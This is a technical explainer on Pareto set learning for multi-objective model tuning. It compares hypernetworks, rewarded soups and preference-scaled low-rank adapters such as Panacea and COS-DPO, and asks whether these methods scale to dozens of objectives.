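# Learning whole Pareto sets with hypernetworks and low-rank adapters, and whether it scales to many objectives

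## What it means to learn a whole Pareto set

Pareto set learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train one model to cover every trade-off between conflicting goals. Ordinarily, a developer fixes the trade-off before training, such as how much directness a chatbot should give up to soften a criticism, and every user gets that compromise. With Pareto set learning, the user instead supplies the trade-off as a short list of weights, and the method returns network parameters suited to them.

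An editor using a writing assistant may want terse, blunt comments, while a first-time author may want warm, cautious ones. A single compromise would suit neither. Two separately trained assistants would suit both, but not a third user who wants comments that are short and kind. A single model that can be adjusted to each user's preferences could serve all three. Researchers have built such models mainly with hypernetworks and low-rank adapters, and have mostly tested them on two goals at a time, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. It is much less clear whether they work with dozens of goals.

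### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

An objective is one quantity to improve, such as a reward score for humour or the loss on one task, and m is the number of objectives. Suppose that m is 2, the objectives are brevity and warmth, and five candidate assistants have these invented scores out of ten:

| Assistant | Brevity | Warmth | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | none |
| B | 8 | 6 | none |
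| C | 5 | 7 | none |
| D | 3 | 9 | none |
| E | 4 | 6 | B and C |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because B is equally warm and briefer, so nobody who cares only about these two objectives has a reason to pick E. The models that no other model dominates (A, B, C and D) form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

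With a neural network, the candidates are all possible settings of its parameters, which are too many to list. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true front is therefore unknown in real applications, and that a front only has meaning relative to a training procedure. A "Pareto front" reported in an experiment is the set of best trade-offs that some procedure reached.

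A preference vector, written λ, is a list of m non-negative weights that sum to one. The editor's might be (0.9, 0.1) and the author's (0.2, 0.8). All preference vectors make up the preference simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, all the weight is on one objective.

### From a preference to a training goal

Gradient-based training needs one number to push up. Linear scalarisation gets it from a weighted sum, where θ stands for the model's parameters and Jᵢ(θ) for its score on objective i:

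L(θ, λ) = λ₁J₁(θ) + λ₂J₂(θ) + … + λₘJₘ(θ)

At λ = (0.3, 0.7), assistant D has the highest score, 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2. B scores 6.6, C 6.4, E 5.4 and A 3.7.

Tchebycheff scalarisation looks only at the worst weighted gap to an ideal score. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, a method for tuning language models, use this form:

T(θ, λ) = the smallest of λᵢ(Jᵢ(θ) − zᵢ) over all objectives i

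Here zᵢ is a score that no model exceeds on objective i, so every gap is zero or negative and training tries to raise the most negative one. Let z be (10, 9), the best score in each column, and keep the same weights. D has a weighted shortfall of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on brevity and none on warmth, so its value is −2.1. C has weighted shortfalls of 1.5 and 1.4, so its value is −1.5. B and E also come to −2.1, and A to −5.6. C therefore has the highest value, although linear scalarisation would not select it under any weights because it lies below the straight line joining B and D. Studies of small networks usually minimise losses, while language-model studies maximise scores, which reverses the signs but doesn't change the reasoning.

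Pareto set learning turns either formula into a goal for the whole simplex. Let φ be one set of shared, trainable parameters, θ(φ, λ) the model built from them for preference λ, and g either of the two scalarisations. The goal is then:

maximise, over φ, the average over λ of g(θ(φ, λ), λ)

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the linear version as the standard problem. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, use the corresponding training loop. At each step, the program draws a random λ, builds the model for that λ, runs it on a batch of data, combines the objectives using the same λ, and updates φ by gradient descent. Afterwards, a user can pick any λ, including one that was never drawn, and get a model without further training. The drawback is that φ has to serve every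 preference at once, so an update that helps the editor may hurt the author.

"Average over λ" also does not specify which preferences to draw most often. Researchers usually draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights, with a setting that concentrates them near the centre of the simplex or near its edges. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, varied that setting for a language model that receives its weights as percentages in the prompt. Draws near the centre worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, where draws near the edges recovered it. The right distribution therefore depends on the objectives, and a developer does not know it before training.

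### Networks, adapters and tuning

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. It takes λ as input and generates all or part of the target network, so the target's weights can vary with λ after training, while an ordinary network's weights are fixed. All the trainable parameters φ belong to the hypernetwork. Navon and colleagues used this approach for image classifiers and similar models, and Liu and colleagues used it for controllers in simulated navigation and robotics tasks. It is difficult to apply to language models because they have billions of weights to output.

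A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, needs far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A (a rank of 8), the update takes 65,536. Across all layers, that is still a lot to generate for each preference. Zhong and colleagues counted nearly 20 million parameters in a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, and expected that generating them would make training difficult and unstable. Panacea instead uses a single adapter and scales parts of it according to λ.

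The score Jᵢ needs a definition too when the model writes text. Zhong and colleagues use the three common ones, where π is the model under training and π₀ a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

- Tuning on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, SFT) takes a data set for each objective, say a collection of humorous replies. Jᵢ is the average log-probability that π gives to those replies.
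- Tuning on rewards (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) lets the model write its own answers, and a separate reward model rᵢ scores them. Jᵢ is the average reward minus β·KL(π‖π₀), a penalty that grows as π drifts away from π₀.
- Tuning on preference pairs (direct preference optimisation, DPO) takes prompts x that each come with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Jᵢ is the average of log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score rises as π moves probability from rejected answers to preferred ones, and no separate reward model is necessary.

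These scores are not interchangeable. A higher log-probability on humorous examples means the model imitates those examples more closely, but people may still not find the model's own jokes funny.

### One run per preference, and rewarded soups

The oldest solution is to choose a grid of preference vectors and train a separate model for each. If every weight is positive, a model that truly maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. This can fail at the corners of the grid, where, as Lee and colleagues note, an objective with zero weight may still be improved without making the others worse. Many researchers treat these separate models as the standard to match. However, training and storing them all takes a lot of compute and storage, and a user whose preference falls between grid points has to accept a model trained for a nearby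 preference.

Rame and colleagues proposed rewarded soups as a substitute that takes less compute. They train one expert model per objective, all from the same pre-trained starting point, and then average the experts' weights, θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ. They choose λ after training by testing the averages on validation samples. This takes m training runs, however many preferences the users have.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless model, so the recipe relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on each objective as the average of the experts' scores, taken in the same proportions. The second is that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, and they justify the simplification by arguing that fine-tuned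 weights stay close to their common starting point. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model mostly support the hypotheses for two rewards. The soup's front was slightly worse than that of separately trained models on a news summarisation task, and slightly better on a Reddit one. With four reward models, they averaged four experts equally, so they tested only one point in the simplex. Zhong and colleagues object that a soup is never trained on intermediate preferences, so the procedure doesn't optimise the blends that most users would ask for.

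Lee and colleagues timed the alternatives on one harmless–helpful task, again with a 7-billion-parameter model. Eleven separate runs, one for each step of 0.1 in the weights, took 101.94 GPU hours. The two-expert soup took 18.53, their reimplementation of Panacea took 20.37, and their own single model took 8.95. Training one model for all preferences therefore takes far less GPU time than training one per preference, but with two objectives it isn't necessarily faster than a soup. A single run is more useful when m is large, since the soup needs another expert for every objective.

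### Measuring a front

Hypervolume, the most common measure, is the volume of score space that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For the five invented assistants and the reference point (0, 0), it is an area of 61. B alone covers 48 of that, so a system that ignored λ and always returned B would still reach 79% of the hypervolume. With the reference point at (3, 1), the lowest score in each column, B's share rises to 93%.

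Karouzos and Aletras (2026) observed something close to this in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per objective and mixes the adapters by λ. They also trained a control with the mixture and the objective weights both fixed at one half, and varied the mixture only at test time. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the control reached a hypervolume of 0.8203, compared with 0.8735 for LambdaMix. But the control's two scores moved by only 0.12 and 0.17 across all preferences, while LambdaMix's moved by 1.93 and 1.98.

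Hypervolumes from different papers are rarely comparable. Lee and colleagues place the reference point a little below the worst score that any compared method reached, so one poorly performing method changes every value. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better. Hypervolume also depends on the number of objectives, m. In a unit cube, a solution halfway along every axis dominates a quarter of the volume when m is 2 and less than a thousandth when m is 10.

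Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective as λ varies. It helps detect systems that ignore λ, but a larger span isn't always better. On a task that combined maths problems with formatting instructions, Karouzos and Aletras found that a system that routes between expert adapters had a larger accuracy span than LambdaMix (0.767 against 0.483) but a lower hypervolume (0.8233 against 0.8895). Its extra range was at the low end of accuracy. Span also doesn't show whether an objective's score rises with its weight, so they count reversals, which are cases where the score drops when the weight goes up.

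The number of non-dominated points is the number of tested preferences that yield a distinct trade-off no other tested preference beats. It doesn't measure how good those trade-offs are. When Karouzos and Aletras rescaled the rewards in a text-rewriting task, the count rose from six to seven out of eleven while hypervolume fell from 0.4378 to 0.3858. The count also becomes less informative with more objectives. If two models' scores are independent and random, the chance that one dominates the other is one half for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten, so with many objectives nearly every point is non-dominated, regardless of its quality.

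The inner product is the weighted sum of the scores, averaged over the tested preferences. It is high when the system does well on the objectives the user weighted most. An objective with large raw scores can dominate it, and the average can hide poor results for a particular preference. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that Panacea had the highest inner product of five methods, 0.670, and the lowest hypervolume, 0.790. They add that the two reward models' scores were almost independent on this task, which left little trade-off between the two objectives.

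Zhong and colleagues also report sparsity and spacing, which measure how evenly solutions lie along the front (lower is better). A system that gave every user the same model would score zero on both, the best possible result. No single measure is enough. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), another study of language-model tuning, reports hypervolume, maximum spread, and compliance with the preference vector.

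### From two objectives to dozens

The number of preference vectors needed to cover the simplex on an evenly spaced grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. Zhong and colleagues tested 21 vectors for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five, with weights in steps of 0.2. For ten objectives they widened the step to 0.25 and still had 715 vectors. At that step, thirty objectives would need 40,920. Weights in steps of 0.25 also allow at most four non-zero entries, so the grid has no vector for a user who cares a little about all ten objectives.

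Training has a similar problem. If a program draws λ uniformly from the simplex, the chance that some objective gets at least half the weight is m/2ᵐ⁻¹, where m is the number of objectives. That chance is 100% for two objectives, about 2% for ten and roughly one in 18 million for thirty. With many objectives, training would almost never cover the weights chosen by the editor who mostly wants brevity. Zhong and colleagues sampled weights near the corners of the simplex more often to compensate, and they leave efficient sampling in higher dimensions as an open problem.

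Karouzos and Aletras tested two objectives at a time, Lee and colleagues up to three, and Zhong and colleagues up to ten. A deployed assistant might have to balance honesty, verbosity, humour, formality and a couple of dozen other qualities. With that many objectives, can one set of shared parameters still give each quality's preference weight its own effect, in the direction the user asked for?

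## Hypernetworks that generate a model for each preference

Navon and colleagues use a hypernetwork that takes λ as its input, which they call a Pareto HyperNetwork. In one of their tests, each image contains two overlapping digits. The first objective is the loss on classifying the top-left digit, and the second is the loss on classifying the bottom-right one. For λ = (0.8, 0.2), the hypernetwork should output a classifier that gives up some accuracy on the bottom-right digit to do better on the top-left one.

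### Training a Pareto HyperNetwork

Each training step has five parts:

1. The program draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Two hidden layers, with 100 units each in this test, turn λ into 100 features, ψ(λ). Every part of the classifier shares these features.
3. A separate output layer, called a head, produces each weight tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). The heads are linear, so each one multiplies ψ(λ) by its own matrix of trained numbers.
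4. The program loads the generated weights θ into the classifier, runs it on a batch of images and computes both losses.
5. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the combined loss for each generated weight, and then continues through the heads and the shared layers to the hypernetwork's own parameters φ. The program updates only φ.

If L is the combined loss, the gradient in the last step is ∇φL = (∂θ/∂φ)ᵀ∇θL. Ordinary training of the classifier would use the factor ∇θL, and ∂θ/∂φ describes how the generated weights change with φ. The program then discards θ and generates new weights for the next λ.

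Navon and colleagues set the Dirichlet concentration to 0.2 in their main experiments, so most sampled preferences are lopsided. With two objectives, about two-thirds of draws give one objective at least 90% of the weight, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. With ten, about 52% of draws give one objective at least half the weight, compared with 2% under uniform sampling. With thirty objectives and the same concentration, only about 4% do. This setting therefore covers users who care mainly about one objective well at ten objectives but mostly misses them at thirty. Results barely changed when Navon and colleagues varied the concentration from 0.1 to 1, but they tested this only on a problem with two objectives.

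### Two ways to combine the losses

The simpler variant uses linear scalarisation, so it needs only one backward pass, however many objectives there are. But a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal models, as it missed assistant C in the invented example.

The other variant uses exact Pareto optimal search (EPO), an algorithm that Mahapatra and Rajan published in 2020. It treats λ as a direction in the space of losses. With ℓᵢ for the loss on objective i, it looks for the Pareto-optimal model where

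λ₁ℓ₁ = λ₂ℓ₂ = … = λₘℓₘ

For λ = (0.8, 0.2), the first loss should end up a quarter of the second. If the losses are currently 0.5 and 0.8, the weighted losses are 0.4 and 0.16, so the first is too high. EPO computes the gradient of each loss separately, then chooses new weights for the losses by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints). The new weights move the model towards both the ray and the front, and may let one loss rise temporarily. Training then backpropagates the reweighted loss into φ.

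A Pareto-optimal model on the ray also has the smallest possible maximum weighted loss, because a model with a lower maximum would be better on every objective. EPO therefore finds the same kind of solution as Tchebycheff scalarisation with an ideal loss of zero, including solutions like C.

EPO makes each step slower because it computes m gradients and solves a linear program. Training took 27 minutes instead of 12 on the digit problem, 1.8 minutes instead of 1.1 on a fairness problem with three objectives, and 0.8 hours instead of 0.2 on a regression problem with seven. The slowdown depends on the task as well as on m, and Navon and colleagues did not test more than seven objectives.

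Small weights can also make a trade-off unattainable. For λ = (0.99, 0.01), the second loss should be 99 times the first, but there may be no Pareto-optimal model with that ratio. EPO then aims for the closest Pareto-optimal model. With thirty objectives, most weights are small, so a user may often get a nearby trade-off instead of the one λ specifies.

### Why a head is larger than the layer it generates

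A head that turns d features into n weights needs n × d trained numbers. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With 100 features, its head needs 6,553,600 numbers, a hundred times as many as the layer. The head for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model needs 1.68 billion. The heads for a whole 7-billion-parameter model would hold 700 billion numbers, or 1.4 terabytes at two bytes each. Training would need several times more memory for gradients and optimiser state.

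Using fewer features reduces the total, but not by enough. The generated weights have the form

θ(λ) = b + ψ₁(λ)a₁ + … + ψ_d(λ)a_d

where b and each a are as large as the whole target network. The hypernetwork thus stores d full-size sets of weights, and λ controls only how much of each to add. A rewarded soup has the same structure, with m expert models as the stored sets and λ itself as the mixing proportions.

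The number of features also has a lower limit. Cheng, Xue and Zhang (2026), in *Parametric Pareto Set Learning for Expensive Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that the Pareto set for m objectives typically has m − 1 dimensions. If a continuous mapping passes through fewer than m − 1 features, some different preferences must produce the same model. Thirty objectives would need at least 29 features, and therefore at least 203 billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model.

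### Generating fewer weights

Researchers can shrink the generated part in several ways. The table lists parameter counts for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer, with ten objectives and 100 shared features. The counts exclude biases, the shared layers and the small chunk descriptors.

| Construction | Numbers generated per preference | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One head for the whole layer | 16.8 million | 1.68 billion |
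| Chunking, with 256 chunks and one head | 16.8 million | 6.6 million |
| Rank-8 adapter | 65,536 | 6.6 million |
| One scale and one shift per output | 8,192 | 819,200 |
| λ as an extra input | none | 40,960 |

Chunking splits the target network into pieces and reuses the same head for many of them. The hypernetwork takes λ and a trained descriptor, a short list of numbers that identifies the piece. Navon and colleagues used this to generate ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.4 million weights. The chunked hypernetwork's hypervolume was similar to or higher than that of five separately trained classifiers, with about a fiftieth of their combined 57 million parameters. But chunking reduces only the number of trained parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, the hypernetwork would still have to compute 7 billion weights for every new λ, and users with different preferences could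 not share one copy of the model in memory.

Another approach, which Navon and colleagues credit to Dosovitskiy and Djolonga (2019), uses the same large matrices for every λ and varies only small conditioning layers between them. Such a layer changes a feature h into u(λ)h + v(λ), with a separate scale u and shift v for each feature, so it can't combine features in a new way. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga call the method loss-conditional because they train the whole network with a weighted loss whose weights change during training.

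Cheng and colleagues generate only the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter. They argue that a hypernetwork with a short input and millions of outputs is hard to train, likely to overfit and unlikely to generalise. A preference vector λ is a short input of this kind, but their hypernetwork instead takes a problem setting, such as the current time in a problem that changes over time, and produces a small network that maps λ to a solution.

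For a language model, the output is still large. Zhong and colleagues counted nearly 20 million parameters in a rank-8 adapter. Heads that generate these from 100 features would need about 2 billion trained parameters, a hundred times as many as the adapter has.

COSMOS (Ruchte and Grabocka, 2021) gives λ to the network as an extra input alongside the data, instead of generating weights. In the first layer, λ shifts each hidden unit up or down, and later layers can turn those shifts into larger changes in behaviour. This construction adds the least overhead of any in the table, and each additional objective adds only one input. But every user shares the same weights, so those weights have to represent all the trade-offs.

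### HyperDPO, later COS-DPO

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HyperDPO*, applied the COSMOS idea to fine-tuning with preference data. They extended direct preference optimisation from pairs of answers to ranked lists. Each prompt or search query comes with candidates y₁ to yₙ, and zᵢⱼ is the share of credit that candidate i gets on objective j. Let s be the new model's score for a candidate and s₀ the original model's score. The loss for objective j is

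Lⱼ(λ) = −average of Σᵢ zᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(βⱼ[s(yᵢ, λ) − s₀(yᵢ)]) and adds up to one over the candidates. With two candidates, one preferred and one rejected, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Training draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution and minimises

λ₁L₁(λ) + … + λₘLₘ(λ) + μ·cos(λ, L(λ))

The last term is a penalty, with strength μ, based on the angle between the preference vector and the loss vector. For λ = (0.8, 0.2), losses of 0.2 and 0.8 give a cosine of 0.47, while two losses of 0.5 give 0.86. The penalty therefore favours low losses on the objectives with the most weight, which helps separate the models for different preferences.

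After training, a user can choose how far the model departs from the original, as well as which objectives to favour. This is possible because, apart from the penalty, which depends on the same losses, the scores enter the training loss only through βⱼ(s − s₀). If s is optimal for one setting of β, then s₀ + (s − s₀)/c is optimal when every βⱼ is c times larger.

The way λ enters depends on the model. For search ranking, Ren and colleagues append λ to the input of a small transformer. A language model takes text tokens, so they designed a method called Hyper Prompt Tuning:

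1. Two small networks turn λ into two thin matrices, whose product is a mask.
2. The mask multiplies, entry by entry, a trained block of eight "virtual tokens", which are input vectors that correspond to no actual words.
3. The model processes the masked block in front of the user's prompt.

Ren and colleagues also train a rank-4 adapter inside the language model, but that adapter is the same for every λ. Only the eight virtual tokens change, so HyperDPO is not strictly a hypernetwork. *COS-DPO*, the 2025 version of the work, drops "Hyper" from the method's name, describes this kind of conditioning as an alternative to hypernetworks, and makes the angle penalty optional.

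Their largest test had five objectives. It used 10,000 web-search queries, and the objectives were two click counts, the time users spent on a page and two quality scores. The original model ranked pages by relevance. Ren and colleagues compared 11 points on each method's front:

| Method | Hypervolume (×10⁻³) | Relevance score | Training time (seconds) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per preference | 1.648 | 0.355 | 14,649 | 551,232 |
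| Soup | 1.468 | 0.382 | 6,062 | 250,615 |
| MO-DPO | 1.263 | 0.360 | 27,060 | 801,792 |
| COS-DPO | 2.039 | 0.432 | 4,043 | 50,432 |

MO-DPO first trains one model per objective and then another for each preference vector. COS-DPO had the highest hypervolume and kept the best relevance score, with the least training. Each of the 11 separate models has 50,112 parameters, and conditioning in COS-DPO adds only 320, which matches five weights connected to 64 hidden units.

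Ren and colleagues conclude that the computation their method needs grows linearly with the number of objectives, while performance barely drops. Tests with only two and five objectives are not enough to establish that trend. Eleven points also cover a five-objective front thinly, since a preference grid with steps of 0.2 has 126 points. In a separate test with two ranking objectives, lowering the Dirichlet concentration from 0.8 to 0.2 widened the front but reduced hypervolume slightly, from 0.1473 to 0.1446. They attribute the loss to a fixed training budget, which leaves the model slightly undertrained across the simplex. With more objectives, the same budget would have to cover a much larger simplex.

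The language-model test had only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, although the diagram of Hyper Prompt Tuning shows weights for quality, safety and verbosity. Ren and colleagues used 83,400 prompts with annotated pairs of answers. On GPT-2, COS-DPO reached a hypervolume of 0.1942, compared with 0.1840 for the soup and 0.1767 for separate models. On a 7-billion-parameter model, COS-DPO and the separate models effectively tied, at 0.1689 and 0.1687, but COS-DPO took 8,520 seconds to train and the separate models took 94,156. These hypervolumes are calculated from losses on the annotated pairs, so they measure how well each model separates better answers from worse ones, not whether the answers it writes are more helpful or less harmful.

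### Hypernetworks that take text or user data

More recent hypernetworks take richer inputs than a list of weights. The hypernetwork in *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) takes a written instruction, such as a request to answer in C++ syntax. It is a trainable copy of the language model with some later layers removed. It outputs a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the original language model's internal activations as that model generates text.

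The hypernetwork was trained on about 16,000 steering instructions, with examples of the desired output. An AI judge then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were following the user's prompt, following the steering instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. On 500 instructions not used in training, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.934, which fell to 0.633 when the hypernetwork had no access to the user's prompt. Putting the steering instruction in the prompt instead scored 1.091.

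Sun and colleagues also found that performance on unseen instructions rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training instructions grew by a constant factor. Text inputs allow the hypernetwork to generalise this way because a new instruction shares words and meaning with earlier ones. Adding a thirty-first objective to a preference vector creates an input that the hypernetwork has never seen and that has no such overlap with the others, so the developer has to retrain the hypernetwork.

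*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of a person's writing to produce a low-rank adapter on a phone. The phone's language model turns the examples into one vector, and small networks turn that vector into the adapter's matrices. Each small network has a narrow middle layer, so every adapter matrix is a mixture of a limited number of learned matrices.

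Augenstein and colleagues tested 1- and 2-billion-parameter models on product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of academic papers. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person actually wrote. The generated adapters scored best or close to best throughout. On reviews and posts, they beat a single shared adapter for more than three-quarters of users in almost every configuration. The researchers expect the method to work poorly for unusual users, because it relies on similarities to people in the training data. With dozens of objectives, many users could have combinations of preferences that training never covered.

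A hypernetwork can also take survey answers as input. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compresses a person's answers into 32 numbers, which a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters turns into a steering vector for an 8-billion-parameter model. The hypernetwork learns to make the model choose the same answers as the person. On new questions from the World Values Survey, steering was 2.61 percentage points more accurate than putting all of the person's known answers in the prompt, but the two methods tied on the questions that divided people most.

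The system could also choose which questions to ask. About eight of the 131 questions gave 94% of the improvement from a full questionnaire. This suggests that a user with dozens of preferences might not have to state each one. But Xu and colleagues do not assign a meaning to each of the 32 numbers, so a user couldn't ask for more honesty by raising one of them. They also found that steering made the model less accurate on some questions where the person held the majority view.

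### Imitating behaviour and finding trade-offs

HyperSteer, the phone adapters and VISTA all learn from examples of correct output. Pareto set learning has no such examples, because nobody knows what the best possible assistant for the preference λ = (0.3, 0.7) would write. We have to find that assistant by training the model to improve the objectives' scores.

A hypernetwork can therefore imitate its training examples perfectly and still produce a model with a poor trade-off. Assistant E scored 4 for brevity and 6 for warmth, while B scored 8 and 6. If all the training examples came from E, a perfect imitation would be wordier than B and no warmer.

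Testing HyperSteer on many instructions does not show whether it can handle many objectives, because the tests applied one instruction at a time and the judge did not measure how much one quality declined as another improved. A developer could train the same hypernetwork on weighted rewards instead of example outputs, but would then need a separate score for every quality and enough training draws to cover the combinations users might choose.

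## Low-rank adapters scaled by the preference vector

A hypernetwork needs far more parameters than the model it generates. In *Pareto Manifold Learning*, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022) instead keep one complete network per objective and average the networks' weights in the proportions given by λ. Rewarded soups do the same, but only after training, while Pareto manifold learning also averages during training. Each training step draws λ, averages the networks, runs a batch of data through the averaged network, weights the losses by the same λ and updates all m networks. The networks start from independent random weights, so their averages are useless until training improves them. Dimitriadis and colleagues conjecture that good models for all trade-offs can lie on a flat surface in parameter space, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three.

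More weight on an objective should also mean a lower loss on it. To encourage this, the program tries several preference vectors on each batch and adds a penalty when a model with more weight on an objective has a higher loss on it than a model with less weight.

The networks tend to become more similar during training. By the chain rule, the gradient for network i is λᵢ times the gradient at the averaged network, so a step of plain gradient descent moves every network in the same direction, by an amount proportional to λᵢ. At λ = (0.5, 0.5), two networks get identical updates. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure*, measured this effect in two networks trained on images of two overlapping digits. The cosine similarity between the networks' weights was almost zero at the start and rose markedly during training, especially in the lower layers.

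Storing complete copies of similar networks is wasteful. With thirty objectives and a 7-billion-parameter model, the copies would have 210 billion parameters in total, about as many as the smallest hypernetwork that could do the same job.

### Replacing full networks with low-rank differences

Let Wᵢ be one layer's weight matrix in network i, and W₀ the plain average of these matrices over all m networks. Because the preference weights sum to one, the averaged layer is exactly

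W(λ) = λ₁W₁ + … + λₘWₘ = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + … + λₘ(Wₘ − W₀)

Chen and Kwok replace each difference Wᵢ − W₀ with a product of two thin matrices, BᵢAᵢ, and add a scaling factor s:

W(λ) = W₀ + s(λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λₘBₘAₘ)

The replacement is the only approximation, and the similarity measurements don't fully justify it. They suggest that the differences are small, but a small difference can still have full rank. For example, adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a large matrix barely changes it, but the product of two thin matrices can't reproduce that change. The evidence for the approximation therefore has to come from the performance of the trained models.

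The method, LORPMAN, trains W₀ and the adapters together for most of the run, then freezes W₀ so that any further improvement has to come from the adapters. On a data set with three tasks, predicting a person's age, gender and race from a photo, freezing W₀ after 80 of 100 epochs gave a hypervolume of 0.314, compared with 0.307 without freezing.

LORPMAN also has a penalty that discourages two adapters from making the same change:

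1. The program flattens each product BᵢAᵢ into one long list of numbers and scales it to length one.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of lists and arranges the results in an m × m table.
3. The penalty is the squared distance between that table and the identity matrix, averaged over layers. It is zero when all the adapters are orthogonal.

On the same face data set, the penalty cut the average correlation between adapters from 0.466 to 0.067 and raised hypervolume from 0.309 to 0.314. But because the penalty acts only on weights, two orthogonal adapters could still change behaviour in the same way, for example by both making a chatbot's answers longer.

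The number of task pairs grows with m², so when m is above three, LORPMAN picks three tasks at random at each step and applies the penalty only to their adapters. The training loss still includes all m tasks. Sampling keeps the computation for the penalty constant as m grows, but the penalty pushes each pair apart much less often, about once in 145 steps with thirty objectives.

Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) proposed the same form at about the same time in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, PaLoRA, sets s to a constant divided by the adapters' rank, uses ranks of four or less, and replaces random preference vectors with a fixed schedule. It can train W₀ from scratch or start from a pre-trained network. LambdaMix, the language-model method that Karouzos and Aletras tested, uses PaLoRA's form with W₀ frozen and every B initially set to zero, so that training starts from the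 original model for every λ.

In all of these methods, adapter i has no training loss of its own. It receives the gradient of the combined loss, multiplied by λᵢ. It is linked to objective i because a large λᵢ gives more weight both to this gradient and to objective i in the combined loss. This link weakens as m grows. Suppose training draws λ uniformly, all objectives have equally large gradients, and every λ still gives the same model. On average, objective i then has twice the weight of each other objective in adapter i's gradient, or 2/(m + 1) of the total weight. This share is 67% for two objectives, 18% for ten and 6% for thirty. With a Dirichlet concentration of 0.2, which favours lopsided preferences, the shares are 86%, 40% and 17%.

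Moving from LORPMAN's small networks to chatbots also removes a safeguard, the separate output layer for each task. In LORPMAN's networks, λ changes only the layers that the tasks share. A chatbot has one output, so the same sentence has to score well on honesty, brevity and humour.

### Panacea

Zhong and colleagues give each objective the smallest possible adapter, a single direction per weight matrix. A direction consists of a right vector v, a left vector u and a number that sets its strength. For an input x, it measures how much of v the input contains and adds a proportional amount of u to the layer's output. Panacea's full update is

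W(λ) = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ) + s(λ₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + λₘuₖ₊ₘvₖ₊ₘᵀ)

This is an SVD-LoRA, named after the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of such terms. The first k directions are shared, and their trainable strengths, σ₁ to σₖ, do not depend on λ. Each of the remaining m directions belongs to one objective, and its strength is s times that objective's preference weight. Zhong and colleagues always set k to 8, so a model for ten objectives has 18 directions per matrix.

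The scale s is also trainable, and each weight matrix has its own. The shared strengths in the experiments were commonly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so a raw preference weight of 0.5 would have been far too large. The right scale also varied between matrices, and fixed scales performed much worse. But all m objectives have to share one s within a matrix.

A regularisation term pushes the left vectors to be orthogonal to one another, and likewise the right vectors. If either set is exactly orthogonal, the objectives' updates are also orthogonal in LORPMAN's sense. All σ and s values start at zero, so Panacea initially leaves the language model unchanged.

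One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws λ and inserts it into the adapters of all the attention and feed-forward layers. It picks the corners of the simplex more often than uniform sampling would.
2. It calculates each objective's score for the resulting model, from example answers, rewards or preference pairs.
3. It combines the scores using the same λ, by either linear or Tchebycheff scalarisation.
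4. It updates u, v, σ and s by gradient descent, leaving W₀ and λ unchanged.

The extra corner draws train each direction to improve its own objective. At the corner for humour, only the humour score counts, and only the humour direction and the shared directions are active.

With example answers, the program scores the λ-adjusted model on every objective's collection of examples. With rewards, the λ-adjusted model writes the answers itself, so it learns from text it would write for a user with that λ. With preference pairs, each objective has its own labels, so the better answer for helpfulness may be the worse one for harmlessness.

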